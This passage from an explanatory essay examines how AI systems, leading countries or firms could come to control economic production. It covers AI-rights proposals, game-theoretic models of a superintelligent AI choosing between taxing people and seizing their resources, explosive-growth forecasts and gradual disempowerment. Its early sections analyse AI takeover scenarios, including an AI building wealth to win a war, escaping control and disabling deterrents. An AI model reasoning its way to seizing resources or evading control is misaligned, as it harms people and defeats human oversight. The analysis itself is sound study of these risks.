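Giving AIs these rights could also make them more dangerous. An AI of moderate power might trade peacefully for years, get rich, and spend the money on becoming powerful enough to win a war against people. People would then be sure to lose, whereas they would have had some chance of winning an earlier war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They would also deny AIs any right to privacy or to make copies of themselves. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would base penalties on how much it helped the AI escape control. These rules might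 work while people could enforce them, but the AI would have the most to gain from breaking them just as people were losing the ability to do so.

Even if the proposal prevented violence and every AI obeyed the law, an AI could still gain control of production. With property rights, it could buy factories, reinvest the profits and eventually own more of the economy than people did. This would be far better for people than a war, and those who had sold to the AI might be very rich.

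### When a much stronger AI would hold back

Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on courts, which a sufficiently strong AI could ignore. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what else would restrain such an AI. He considers an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips, then weakens people's position step by step.

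In his first game, people still have a government that can punish the AI. The AI decides whether to buy zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, perhaps by cutting off its electricity. However large the penalty would be for the AI, they will impose it only if they would lose less by doing so than by letting the theft go. If they would lose 50 by letting the theft go and 30 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, the AI knows that they will accept the loss of 50, and it steals.

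Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. People can move some of their mining to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much. A patient AI will take a moderate amount each year so that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which the AIs compete for people by taking less. This competition would not protect people if the AIs agreed among themselves to take everything.

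The next game has only one AI and nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has a stake in its prosperity. If the AI takes all the zinc this year, people will have little reason to mine any next year. A patient AI will instead tax the zinc and leave people enough to keep mining. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate to give people the confidence to open new mines. Thompson says that an AI that enslaved people would have similar reasons to pay for their food, healthcare and education. But those reasons would apply only as far as the spending raised output, so they might not extend to people too old or ill to work.

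Thompson's last game, adapted from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, gives the AI only one chance to take anything. If people have a large stock of zinc, the AI will steal it. So they produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves the AI almost nothing worth taking, but they offer to mine more if it pays in advance. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, while ignoring people and doing something else would be worth 40 now. The AI will pay if it values a delayed unit at 80 percent or more of an immediate one.

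The last game is the least convincing. It ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI never has a chance to take back what it paid. It also assumes that people can refuse to work. An AI with overwhelming force might threaten the miners or find officials willing to organise production for it, as the Germans did in occupied France. And millions of people would all have to keep their stocks low, although each would be safer and more comfortable with something saved.

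Thompson argues that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people cannot credibly threaten to punish it, they have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### A test of patience

The third condition can be checked with simple numbers. Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc a year. The AI can take all 100 once, after which output ends, or take 60 every year. Its discount factor is the value it puts today on a unit it will receive next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's unit is worth 0.9 now and the following year's is worth 0.81.

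A tax of 60 a year that starts now and never stops is worth 60 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. If δ is above 0.4, this is more than the 100 the AI would get by taking everything. So even an AI that values next year's zinc at half of this year's will prefer the tax. At a discount factor of 0.9, the tax is worth 600.

Thompson expects a powerful AI to be very patient, because software doesn't age and can keep backups. To prefer trade, it would also have to expect the income to continue. OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. An AI in Thompson's third game would be too strong for people to replace, but a newer AI might displace it. If it expected a 70 percent chance of being displaced each year and cared only about zinc it would receive itself, its discount factor would be at most 0.3, and it would take the 100 immediately.

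This creates a dilemma for people who design AI. Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley have suggested that AIs with short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted could backfire, because a powerful AI that didn't care about next year would have no reason to leave people anything. But his warning applies to an AI that can already take everything, and a short-sighted AI might be less likely to spend years getting into that position.

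### If the AI can do without people

In this test, output ends when the AI takes everything. Thompson makes the milder assumption that the AI gets less each year after a seizure than it would from a tax. That assumption is reasonable if only people can mine zinc. He justifies it partly by comparative advantage, since a superintelligent AI might have more valuable uses for its computing power than running a mine.

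Suppose instead that the AI can seize the mines and work them with its own machines, earning 90 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 900, while the tax is still worth 600, so seizure is more profitable if it costs less than 300. In that case the AI takes everything, even though it is as patient as before and only two of Thompson's three conditions hold.

Patience now has the opposite effect. The table shows the highest cost at which seizure would leave the AI no worse off than taxing people at 60 a year.

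| What the AI would earn each year without people | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 75 | 30 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 90 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |

When the AI needed people, patience made it less likely to seize what they had. Once it can earn more without them, patience makes it willing to bear a higher cost to seize control, because a patient AI gives more weight to the extra income in later years. If it would earn less than 60 a year without people, it would keep taxing them even if a seizure cost it nothing. The argument for trade therefore depends on how well the AI could replace people and how much a fight would cost it.

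Seizure could also fail. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing and a successful one gave it the full income of 900, it would need a better than two in three chance of success to prefer seizure to keeping a tax worth 600. An AI might accept those odds, or it might wait for better ones while it collected the tax and used some of it to build machines that would replace people. But people who saw this coming would have a reason to act while the AI still needed them, which is the problem of shifting power that Goldstein describes.

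The two sides might still reach a settlement. Suppose a seizure would cost the AI 100. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is equivalent to 10 a year, so the AI could pay people up to 10 a year to hand over the mines peacefully and be no worse off than if it had fought. Barnett would then be right that compromise is better than war for both sides. But people would get at most 10 a year, whereas they kept 40 of the 100 units they produced when the AI needed them.

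### How defenders of trade reply

Salib and Goldstein's main reply is that a fight would do an AI more harm than people imagine. To avoid that harm, an AI would need weapons that killed people while leaving mines, power stations and factories intact, and that worked too fast for anyone to respond. Retreating armies have often burned their own crops to keep them from the enemy, and people might similarly build a system that would wreck the production of advanced AI chips if an AI ever tried to take over. This would hurt the AI badly but do less harm to people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

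In the zinc example, such a system could be enough to deter a seizure. If the damage cut the AI's income after a seizure from 90 a year to 50, the seizure would be worth at most 500, and the AI would go on collecting its tax. But the threat works only if the AI can't disable the system first. The system might also go off by accident, and an AI would have a reason to attack before people finished building it. An off switch that worked only some of the time might be easier to build, and Salib and Goldstein point out that it would still make an attack riskier.

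Salib and Goldstein also suggest making people harder to replace. People could learn skills that complement what AIs do, and brain-computer implants might one day help them keep up. AIs might pay for this, just as American firms invest in workers and factories overseas. But an AI would invest in people only if they gave a better return than another machine. They acknowledge that many American workers never adapted when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and AI could make skills obsolete much faster.

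Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing people make. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them incidentally, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would need to offer something it wanted, most obviously land or energy, but an AI strong enough to ignore their governments might take those anyway.

Barnett replies that AIs might respect people's property even once their work is worth nothing. He expects AIs to live under laws and make long-term plans that rely on secure property. Each AI will also become obsolete when better ones appear, so it may not want to set a precedent for robbing those who can no longer compete. Similarly, old people in rich countries mostly keep their savings, although younger people could easily overpower them.

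AIs might, however, manage to rob people while respecting one another's property. Human rulers have often singled out one group in this way. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. As Barnett's argument would predict, the damage spread far beyond those merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with anyone in Portugal because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The Inquisition lasted nearly three centuries despite this damage.

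## How one country or company could outgrow the rest

A leading country or company might come to dominate production simply by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson made this case in an August 2025 essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He called his ideas speculative and held his conclusions lightly. He asked only whether the economics would allow it, setting aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. If the economics do allow it, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms.

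### Why growth might speed up

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, which means by a similar percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change, so a US economy eight times as large as Britain's today would still be eight times as large in a century. In superexponential growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two countries follow the same superexponential path, the one further along it grows faster and pulls away.

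For most of history, people could turn output into more workers. A better harvest fed more children, who grew up to farm more land and have more ideas, some of which improved later harvests. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that this loop helps explain why world output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a fairly constant rate for about 150 years.

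AI could restore the loop if machines could do any work people do. A firm could spend its income on chips and robots, which would do more work and earn money for still more of them.

This alone would not make growth superexponential. In the simplest model in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If each robot always builds one, 100 robots become 200 after a year, 400 after two and 800 after three. That growth is extremely fast, but its rate is constant, so a country with twice as many robots as its rival would keep exactly twice as many. If better technology lets each robot build one robot in the first year, two in the second and three in the third, 100 robots become 200, then 600, then 2,400. This growth is superexponential because its rate rises each year.

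Land could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek show that if production also needs an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, steadily improving technology gives exponential growth again. If land earned 5 percent of all income and technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would still eventually grow by 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent without the automation. But two countries whose technology improved at the same pace would both grow at that rate. The larger one would outgrow the smaller only if its technology improved faster, perhaps because a larger economy can pay for more research.

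### Why most economists expect less

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was that the US economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year, slightly more than the 2 percent or so that governments and private forecasters usually expect. The economists saw a 14 percent chance that, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that case, their median growth forecast was only 3.5 percent a year, with a plausible range for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent.

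Some of the economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Others said that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, or that ageing populations and trade wars would offset some of the gains. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10 percent or more, because none ever has. AI has improved quickly since the survey closed, and some of the economists might now think the rapid scenario more likely, but most of their reasons concern how slowly the rest of the economy changes.

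Another reason is that an economy depends on many kinds of work at once, so the slowest can hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these "weak links". In one version of their formula, an economy with two tasks produces

Y = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each task that get done. If half the workers do each task and both amounts are 10, output is 5. Suppose AI then does an unlimited amount of the first task for nothing. Output rises to 10. If all the workers move to the second task, they can do 20 of it, and output rises to 20. The economy is four times as large as before, but it can't grow any further until somebody gets better at the second task. In research, for example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes, a person still has to decide which matrix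 to invert.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data and used it to project future growth. When they assumed that AI would continue the historical pattern of automation, growth rose to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy would automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth became explosive, but not until about 2060.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) replied to this objection in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They modelled an economy that spends part of its output on research, where progress in one field of research helps the others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of the work elsewhere made growth explode within six years. They found that bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation spread to new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's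 historical data suggest that automation has usually spread slowly, so the two groups disagree partly about whether AI will follow the same pattern.

Automated research might also be limited by how much of it can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try one improvement before they could design the next. A million AI researchers might likewise spend much of their time repeating one another's work or waiting for results. Better tools for dividing up research would help, but if they improved too slowly, growth might rise to a higher rate and stay there, in which case a larger economy would not automatically pull away from a smaller one.

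Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from different assumptions about how completely AI replaces people. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists estimates that AI will raise output by a total of 1 to 45 percent, mostly over about ten years, all assuming that AI replaces human work only in part. It also lists a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do everything and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. Full automation had a smaller effect in simulations by RAND, where annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with AI that could completely replace workers than with AI that only assisted them.

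### A worked example

To show how an economic lead could widen, Forethought uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years that have passed, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this formula, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

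Suppose the world has two economies, with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/1200. The larger one starts out growing at 5 percent a year and the smaller at 3.3 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

The two economies' shares of total output barely change in the first ten years. By year 18 the larger economy is growing 50 percent a year and the smaller about 8 percent, and less than two years later the larger one produces nearly everything. The smaller economy's output has almost tripled, so its people have not become poorer, but it now makes up a tiny part of the total.

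The smaller economy is always ten years behind the larger one, reaching 60 in year 10 and 120 in year 20, but that delay matters more as growth speeds up. In a similar example from Davidson, one country is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, so the larger is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader will be 128 times as large.

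The formula can't hold for long. In year 20 it makes the larger economy infinite, and in year 19.9 that economy would double in about 18 days. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, machines and infrastructure might double in weeks, but growth could level off long before then. The formula also leaves out trade and diffusion and gives both countries the same k. A small country that adopted AI quickly might have a higher k than a large one that didn't.

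### Why the leader needs more than half

When countries trade, the formula applies to their combined economy. If American firms can buy German machines and sell software to German firms, growth depends on what the two countries produce together. Davidson therefore expects larger trading blocs, rather than larger countries, to grow faster.

If the United States, with its quarter of world output, stopped trading while everyone else traded freely, it would start with 25 units of output and the rest of the world with 75. With the same k as before, after 15 years the rest of the world would have 1,200 and the United States about 36, or 3 percent of the total. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output.

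Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could get past half by trading only on terms that raised its share, because others could refuse, and the country would then do worse than they would. He adds that the United States has not traded its way to a majority of world output in the past hundred years. A country that already had more than half would be in a much better position, because it could threaten to stop trading and would still do better than the others if it did.

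At any speed of growth that seems physically plausible, a leader would need either a comfortable majority or some other advantage to outgrow the rest. If the two economies in the example had started with 51 and 49 percent of output, the larger would have been just under a year ahead. To reach 99 percent, it would have had to grow until its output was doubling in less than two days.

The other 75 percent might also not act as a single bloc. *Playing with Blocs* sorts countries by how their costs of trading with the United States and China changed between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter moved towards the United States, a quarter towards China, and half towards neither. Serfaty and Stumpner (2026), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model*, find that neutral countries typically gain when blocs stop trading with each other, which gives members of any bloc a reason to leave it.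 If countries producing a third of the other 75 percent kept trading freely with the United States, each side would have 50 percent.

The United States would have the same problem holding its allies together, but its allies are already rich. In one older count, reported in the South China Morning Post's *US-China decoupling*, the American bloc produced 68 percent of world output and the Chinese bloc about a quarter. A bloc of democracies could therefore pass Davidson's threshold without any growth from AI, though its members might fear that some of them would later break away and outgrow the others.

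### Could a single country reach half?

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly produce more than half of world output by itself, because the country that leads in AI would grow faster than the others for a while. He compares this with the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If it grew eightfold relative to theirs, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce almost three quarters of the total. China, which now produces about a fifth of world output, would reach two thirds with the same relative growth.

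The eightfold rise spans 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before the industrial revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share of world output at about 1 percent in 1500, 3 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870, so it grew about threefold over the period that includes the industrial revolution. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of theirs to an equal amount. The United States would then have exactly half of world output, which is around Davidson's threshold rather than far beyond it.

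Britain also never came close to producing most of the world's output, because it started with a small share and other countries industrialised before it could get much further. Having the new technology early mattered far more than size. China, the largest economy, did not pull ahead, although the formula would suggest that it should have. According to Maddison, China produced about a third of world output in 1820, six times as much as Britain, but less than a tenth by 1913.

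That history counts against the formula but in some ways supports Davidson's conclusion, because the country that leads in AI would get its benefits early. If AI let the United States grow at Hanson's 45 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to more than half in a little over three years. At 30 percent a year, it would take almost five. The United States could therefore reach the threshold if it kept the technology to itself for a few years, which is a long time in AI. If its lead lasted only six months, its share would rise to about 28 percent, even at the higher rate.

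### What cutting off trade would cost

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson cites advanced chips, whose production involves essential steps in many countries. A leading country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate the foreign steps, and its output would fall in the meantime.

He replies that everyone else would suffer too. If trade stopped and output fell by two-thirds on both sides, a leader that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half of what remained, and could still outgrow the others. In the earlier example, 60 and 40 would become 20 and about 13.

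This works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output, which would be something of a coincidence. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 and everyone else's only from 40 to 25, the leader would be behind. To avoid falling behind after losing two thirds of its output, the leader would need the others to lose at least half of theirs. If it had started with 51 percent, it would fall behind unless its percentage loss was at most slightly larger than theirs.

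Ordinary trade figures suggest much smaller losses than Davidson's. Americans spend about 8 cents of every dollar on imports. In *The US Gains from Trade*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review estimates that cutting off all imports would cost the country 2 to 8 percent of GDP. But these estimates are for today's whole economy, and such models usually allow firms time to adjust. Losses in the first few months could be much larger, especially if growth had come to depend on chips that only foreigners could make.

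The leader has some advantage because it is larger. If each side sells the other 12 units of goods a year, that is a fifth of the leader's 60 units but almost a third of the others' 40. What they sell also matters, since even a shortage of cheap goods can cause problems, as it did for carmakers that ran short of Nexperia's chips.

The losses from cutting off trade would probably depend most on which countries were in the leader's bloc. According to a count reported by the South China Morning Post, more than half of world trade took place within the American bloc and 6 percent within China's, so China's bloc would probably lose more if the two stopped trading with each other. But if the United States cut itself off from its allies too, it would lose most of the trade behind this advantage and access to many of the firms its chip industry relies on.

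Davidson argues that a leader might accept a large loss because it would soon recover. How soon depends on when the loss comes. Suppose the leader in the worked example loses two thirds of its output and has to regrow it under the same formula. The loss would set it back 40 years at the start, when its output is 60, but only about ten weeks in year 19.9, when its output is 12,000. So the leader would have good reason to keep trading until growth was very fast. But that would give the others years of access to its products, and Davidson's greatest doubt about the whole argument is that they would copy its technology.

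Trade might not have to stop suddenly. Davidson thinks it especially plausible that a leader would reduce its dependence gradually, so that its output kept growing, though more slowly for a time. Or it could threaten to cut off trade and negotiate a deal that spared both sides the losses and still let it pull ahead. The others might accept a slow decline to avoid a collapse.

### Resources in space

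The smaller economy in the worked example is ten years behind, but it would catch up if output had a limit. Suppose that no technology can raise either economy's output above 12,000. The leader reaches that limit in year 19.9 and stops growing. The smaller economy reaches it ten years later, and the two are then equal. The leader could stay ahead only if it used those ten years to take something the smaller economy could not get back.

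Davidson suggests that one country or company could outgrow the rest by taking the energy and materials of the solar system. Nobody owns these resources yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output around a billionfold if it didn't run out of raw materials.

People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. But if energy use doubled every year, it would match that rate in about 12 years. If an economy grew as fast as Davidson imagines, there would be a strong reason to expand into space fairly soon.

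It is less clear that one country could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves the question open. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources in space, particularly if other countries realised that letting it have more would leave them at its mercy. Its share would then stay the same. But if the first country to reach space had a large enough advantage, it might claim more than 90 percent.

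A temporary lead could become permanent even if every country got resources in proportion to its output. A country that produced 90 percent of world output for only ten years could claim 90 percent of the solar system during those years. Other countries would eventually learn to build equally good machines, but they would have much less energy and material to run and build them with.

Using resources from space to outgrow others would be harder to do without breaking international norms than outgrowing them on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, although governments disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there. The leading country or company might ignore the treaty, or promise not to use its new resources against anyone. Other countries would have to decide whether to believe that promise while they could still respond.

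### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world by itself. He thinks this unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

To outgrow the rest, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before its rivals do, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage those rivals. No company has such a monopoly now. A company that gained one would still have to build a huge stock of machines before others caught up.

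Davidson imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. That is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend this year. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, the company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year when AI first matched people at all kinds of work. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that he should have considered the more powerful AI that might exist after a burst of automated software research, which made monthly doubling more plausible to him.

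The target of $400 trillion may be too high. Much of the world's capital is buildings and roads, which can't make more of themselves. A company that owned most of the machines that could build other machines might outgrow everyone else while it still owned only a small share of the world's capital, measured at today's prices.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson is too cautious about this. In a discussion of the essay, he described a company that keeps its best AI for itself and sells weaker versions. Customers still buy them because they are much better than anything rivals can offer. The company spends the income on raw materials and human labour to build robots and robot factories. It doesn't sell these machines if they might help someone else compete. Eventually its robots can supply and reproduce themselves, and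 the company no longer needs to buy or sell anything.

Every trade in Kokotajlo's scenario benefits both sides. The company's suppliers and workers get rich. But they are paid in money, which is only useful for buying what someone is willing to sell. Once the company produces most of what is worth having and doesn't need their goods or labour, it has no reason to accept their money. Suppliers who expected this might demand robots or shares in the company instead of cash. A few might be able to insist, if they made something the company could not quickly replace.

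A factory in Germany would be subject to German taxes whoever owned it, and any government would be alarmed to see a private company acquire enough industry to equip an army. Davidson thinks such a company would have to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and make officials dependent on its services.

Kokotajlo's company would also have to work very fast. He put the chance that superintelligent AIs could develop machines such as nanobots, tiny robots that could build things molecule by molecule, in less than three months at more than 5 percent but less than 50. The AIs would work out most of the design from theory, then run the necessary experiments in thousands of laboratories at once. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. He suggested that the most plausible route for a company might begin with a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that doubled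 every month. Six doublings would bring that capital to only $16 trillion, so the doubling time would have to keep shrinking as the company learned to improve the robots. Davidson would still bet against the company, though with less confidence than when he wrote the essay.

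## Whether competition keeps production in many hands

The company in Kokotajlo's scenario keeps its best AI for itself and uses it to build whatever it needs. Robin Hanson imagined a similar firm, which he called UberTool, in a November 2008 blog post, the first of those collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Companies that make tools also use tools. A firm might use its lathes to make better drills, then use the drills to make better lathes. Hanson thought that the gains from such loops usually run out quickly, and that no more than three loops in history had changed how fast the world economy grows. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose founders believe they have found a set of tools that will go on improving one another. They sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements secret, and plan to continue until their costs are low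 enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

### The nearest thing to a real UberTool

Hanson's best example of a real attempt was the research group Douglas Engelbart led in California in the 1960s. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the system of links the web later used. The team understood what the important tools of the next few decades would look like, and used its own tools to build better ones. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

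Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson also wrote that the best competitor's lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, but small if firms buy from one another, because the winner's gains are then partly its suppliers' gains.

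Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. He also agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to take over the world, but he thought the reasons would not apply to a capable enough AI. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of thinking, such as typing and rearranging text, but people still had to do the hard part in their heads. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. The true gain would be 2 percent.

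Such gains also fade. If a 50 percent boost leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent, the team's productivity levels off at about two thirds above where it started. Such a team won't beat an outside world with a thousand times as many researchers.

A firm also gets most of its progress from other people. In Yudkowsky's example, a firm that makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses becomes 50 percent better at research, and its overall progress speeds up by half a percent. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold improvement would not quite double its rate of progress, but a thousandfold improvement would multiply it by about 11. No human team could improve that much, but Yudkowsky thought an AI might if it could take over more and more of the work that outside engineers now do.

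AI agents have begun to do some of this work. They write, test and repair software, which is much of what engineers at an AI developer do, but people still build the data centres the agents run on.

This fits Yudkowsky's account better than anything Engelbart achieved. But AI developers such as Anthropic depend on other firms for much of their computing power. They also sell their AI to the public, including potential competitors, whereas UberTool would have kept it for its own use.

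### How fast organisations change

Even a very capable AI might change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often kept a layout designed for a single steam engine. The large gains came much later, after they rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers.

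AI has improved a great deal since 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for that. They expect how fast people and organisations change to matter more than what AI can do. Software may be an exception, because a programmer can test AI-written code by running it, whereas a hospital can't safely test a new treatment plan by trying it out.

AI sales are consistent with slow adoption. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output, so most firms are probably not spending much on AI yet. This is rough evidence, because a firm might change a lot by using a tool that costs little.

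Even if existing firms change slowly, that would not rule out UberTool. A company that kept its best tools to itself could enter an industry directly, without persuading anyone else to adopt them, and rivals that took ten years to reorganise would be easier to beat. This could happen quickly in software or design, where a new firm needs little more than computing power. In mining or house building, UberTool would also have to find sites, obtain permits, train crews and win over customers, so it would face many of the same delays as everyone else.

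### What limits the size of a firm

Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms running everything. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) points out that most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation. A firm does better to make a part itself if the part must fit closely with the firm's other decisions, or if a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying the part is usually cheaper, and the firm stays smaller.

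Large firms are also hard to run. Workers hide mistakes, managers compete for promotion, and departments withhold information from each other. Suppose each worker earns a firm 10 more than she costs to employ, but coordinating n workers costs 0.01 × n². Profit is highest with 500 workers, and each worker after that adds more to the cost of coordination than she earns the firm. If coordination became ten times cheaper, the most profitable size would be 5,000 workers, and if it cost nothing, the firm would have no reason to stop growing.

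*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that AI could remove most of this cost. If all of a firm's workers were AIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, the firm would not need to monitor them or design bonuses to keep them honest. Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not control everything if efficiency is all that matters. Some governments might notice this, nationalise their industries, put them under one AI and outcompete countries that refused.

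Whether production stays in many hands may depend as much on knowledge as on motives. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and nobody can write it down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) consider what would happen if AI could record that knowledge.

They consider a chain of cafés. If a café's manager owns the ovens, she has a strong reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes, because she could profit from that knowledge even if she fell out with the chain. If headquarters owns the ovens, it can coordinate all the cafés, but she has less reason to learn. When her knowledge exists only in her head, it is better that she owns the ovens. Once AI can extract that knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own the ovens and still have what she knows.

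Central ownership is then sure to be more efficient if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of cafés, K is how many of them headquarters can keep track of, λ is how many times more an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of that yield a manager could get on her own without coordination. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés, λ must be above 12. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, λ need only be above 1.2.

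Something like this has already happened in retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to direct from headquarters when each store mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. The four largest US retailers' market share has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Across the US private sector, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that spend heavily on information technology have tended to grow larger.

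This supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction of larger firms, but not the idea that one firm will run everything. Four retailers with 40 percent of the market still compete with one another and with other retailers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. Some situations are too rare for AI to have learned from, a distant computer may react too slowly, and people may want a human judge or pilot. AIs also may not work together smoothly, since several studies found that teams of AI agents often did no better than one good agent.

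AI could also make small firms more viable. If it becomes cheap to find suppliers and to write and check contracts, firms will have less reason to make things themselves instead of buying them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with only one human member. If several firms have AI of similar quality, all of them can grow, so cheaper coordination might produce a few very large firms in each industry rather than one dominant firm. Competition law might stop those large firms from merging.

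### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Production could therefore stay in the hands of many firms in many countries. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might still lose control of it, because competition would push every firm and government to rely on people less. This would not require a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AIs.

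They first explain why the economy serves people now. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain from supplying it, and because the customer has money. Most people get that money by working. Wages have been about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. The economy can't run without people, who have to be paid, so it serves their welfare even though nobody designed it to.

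Suppose AI becomes better than people at most work, including investment and hiring. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals. AI workers can run all day and need no pension, and governments tax and regulate them less than human employees. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession will stop training for it, which gives firms even more reason to use AI.

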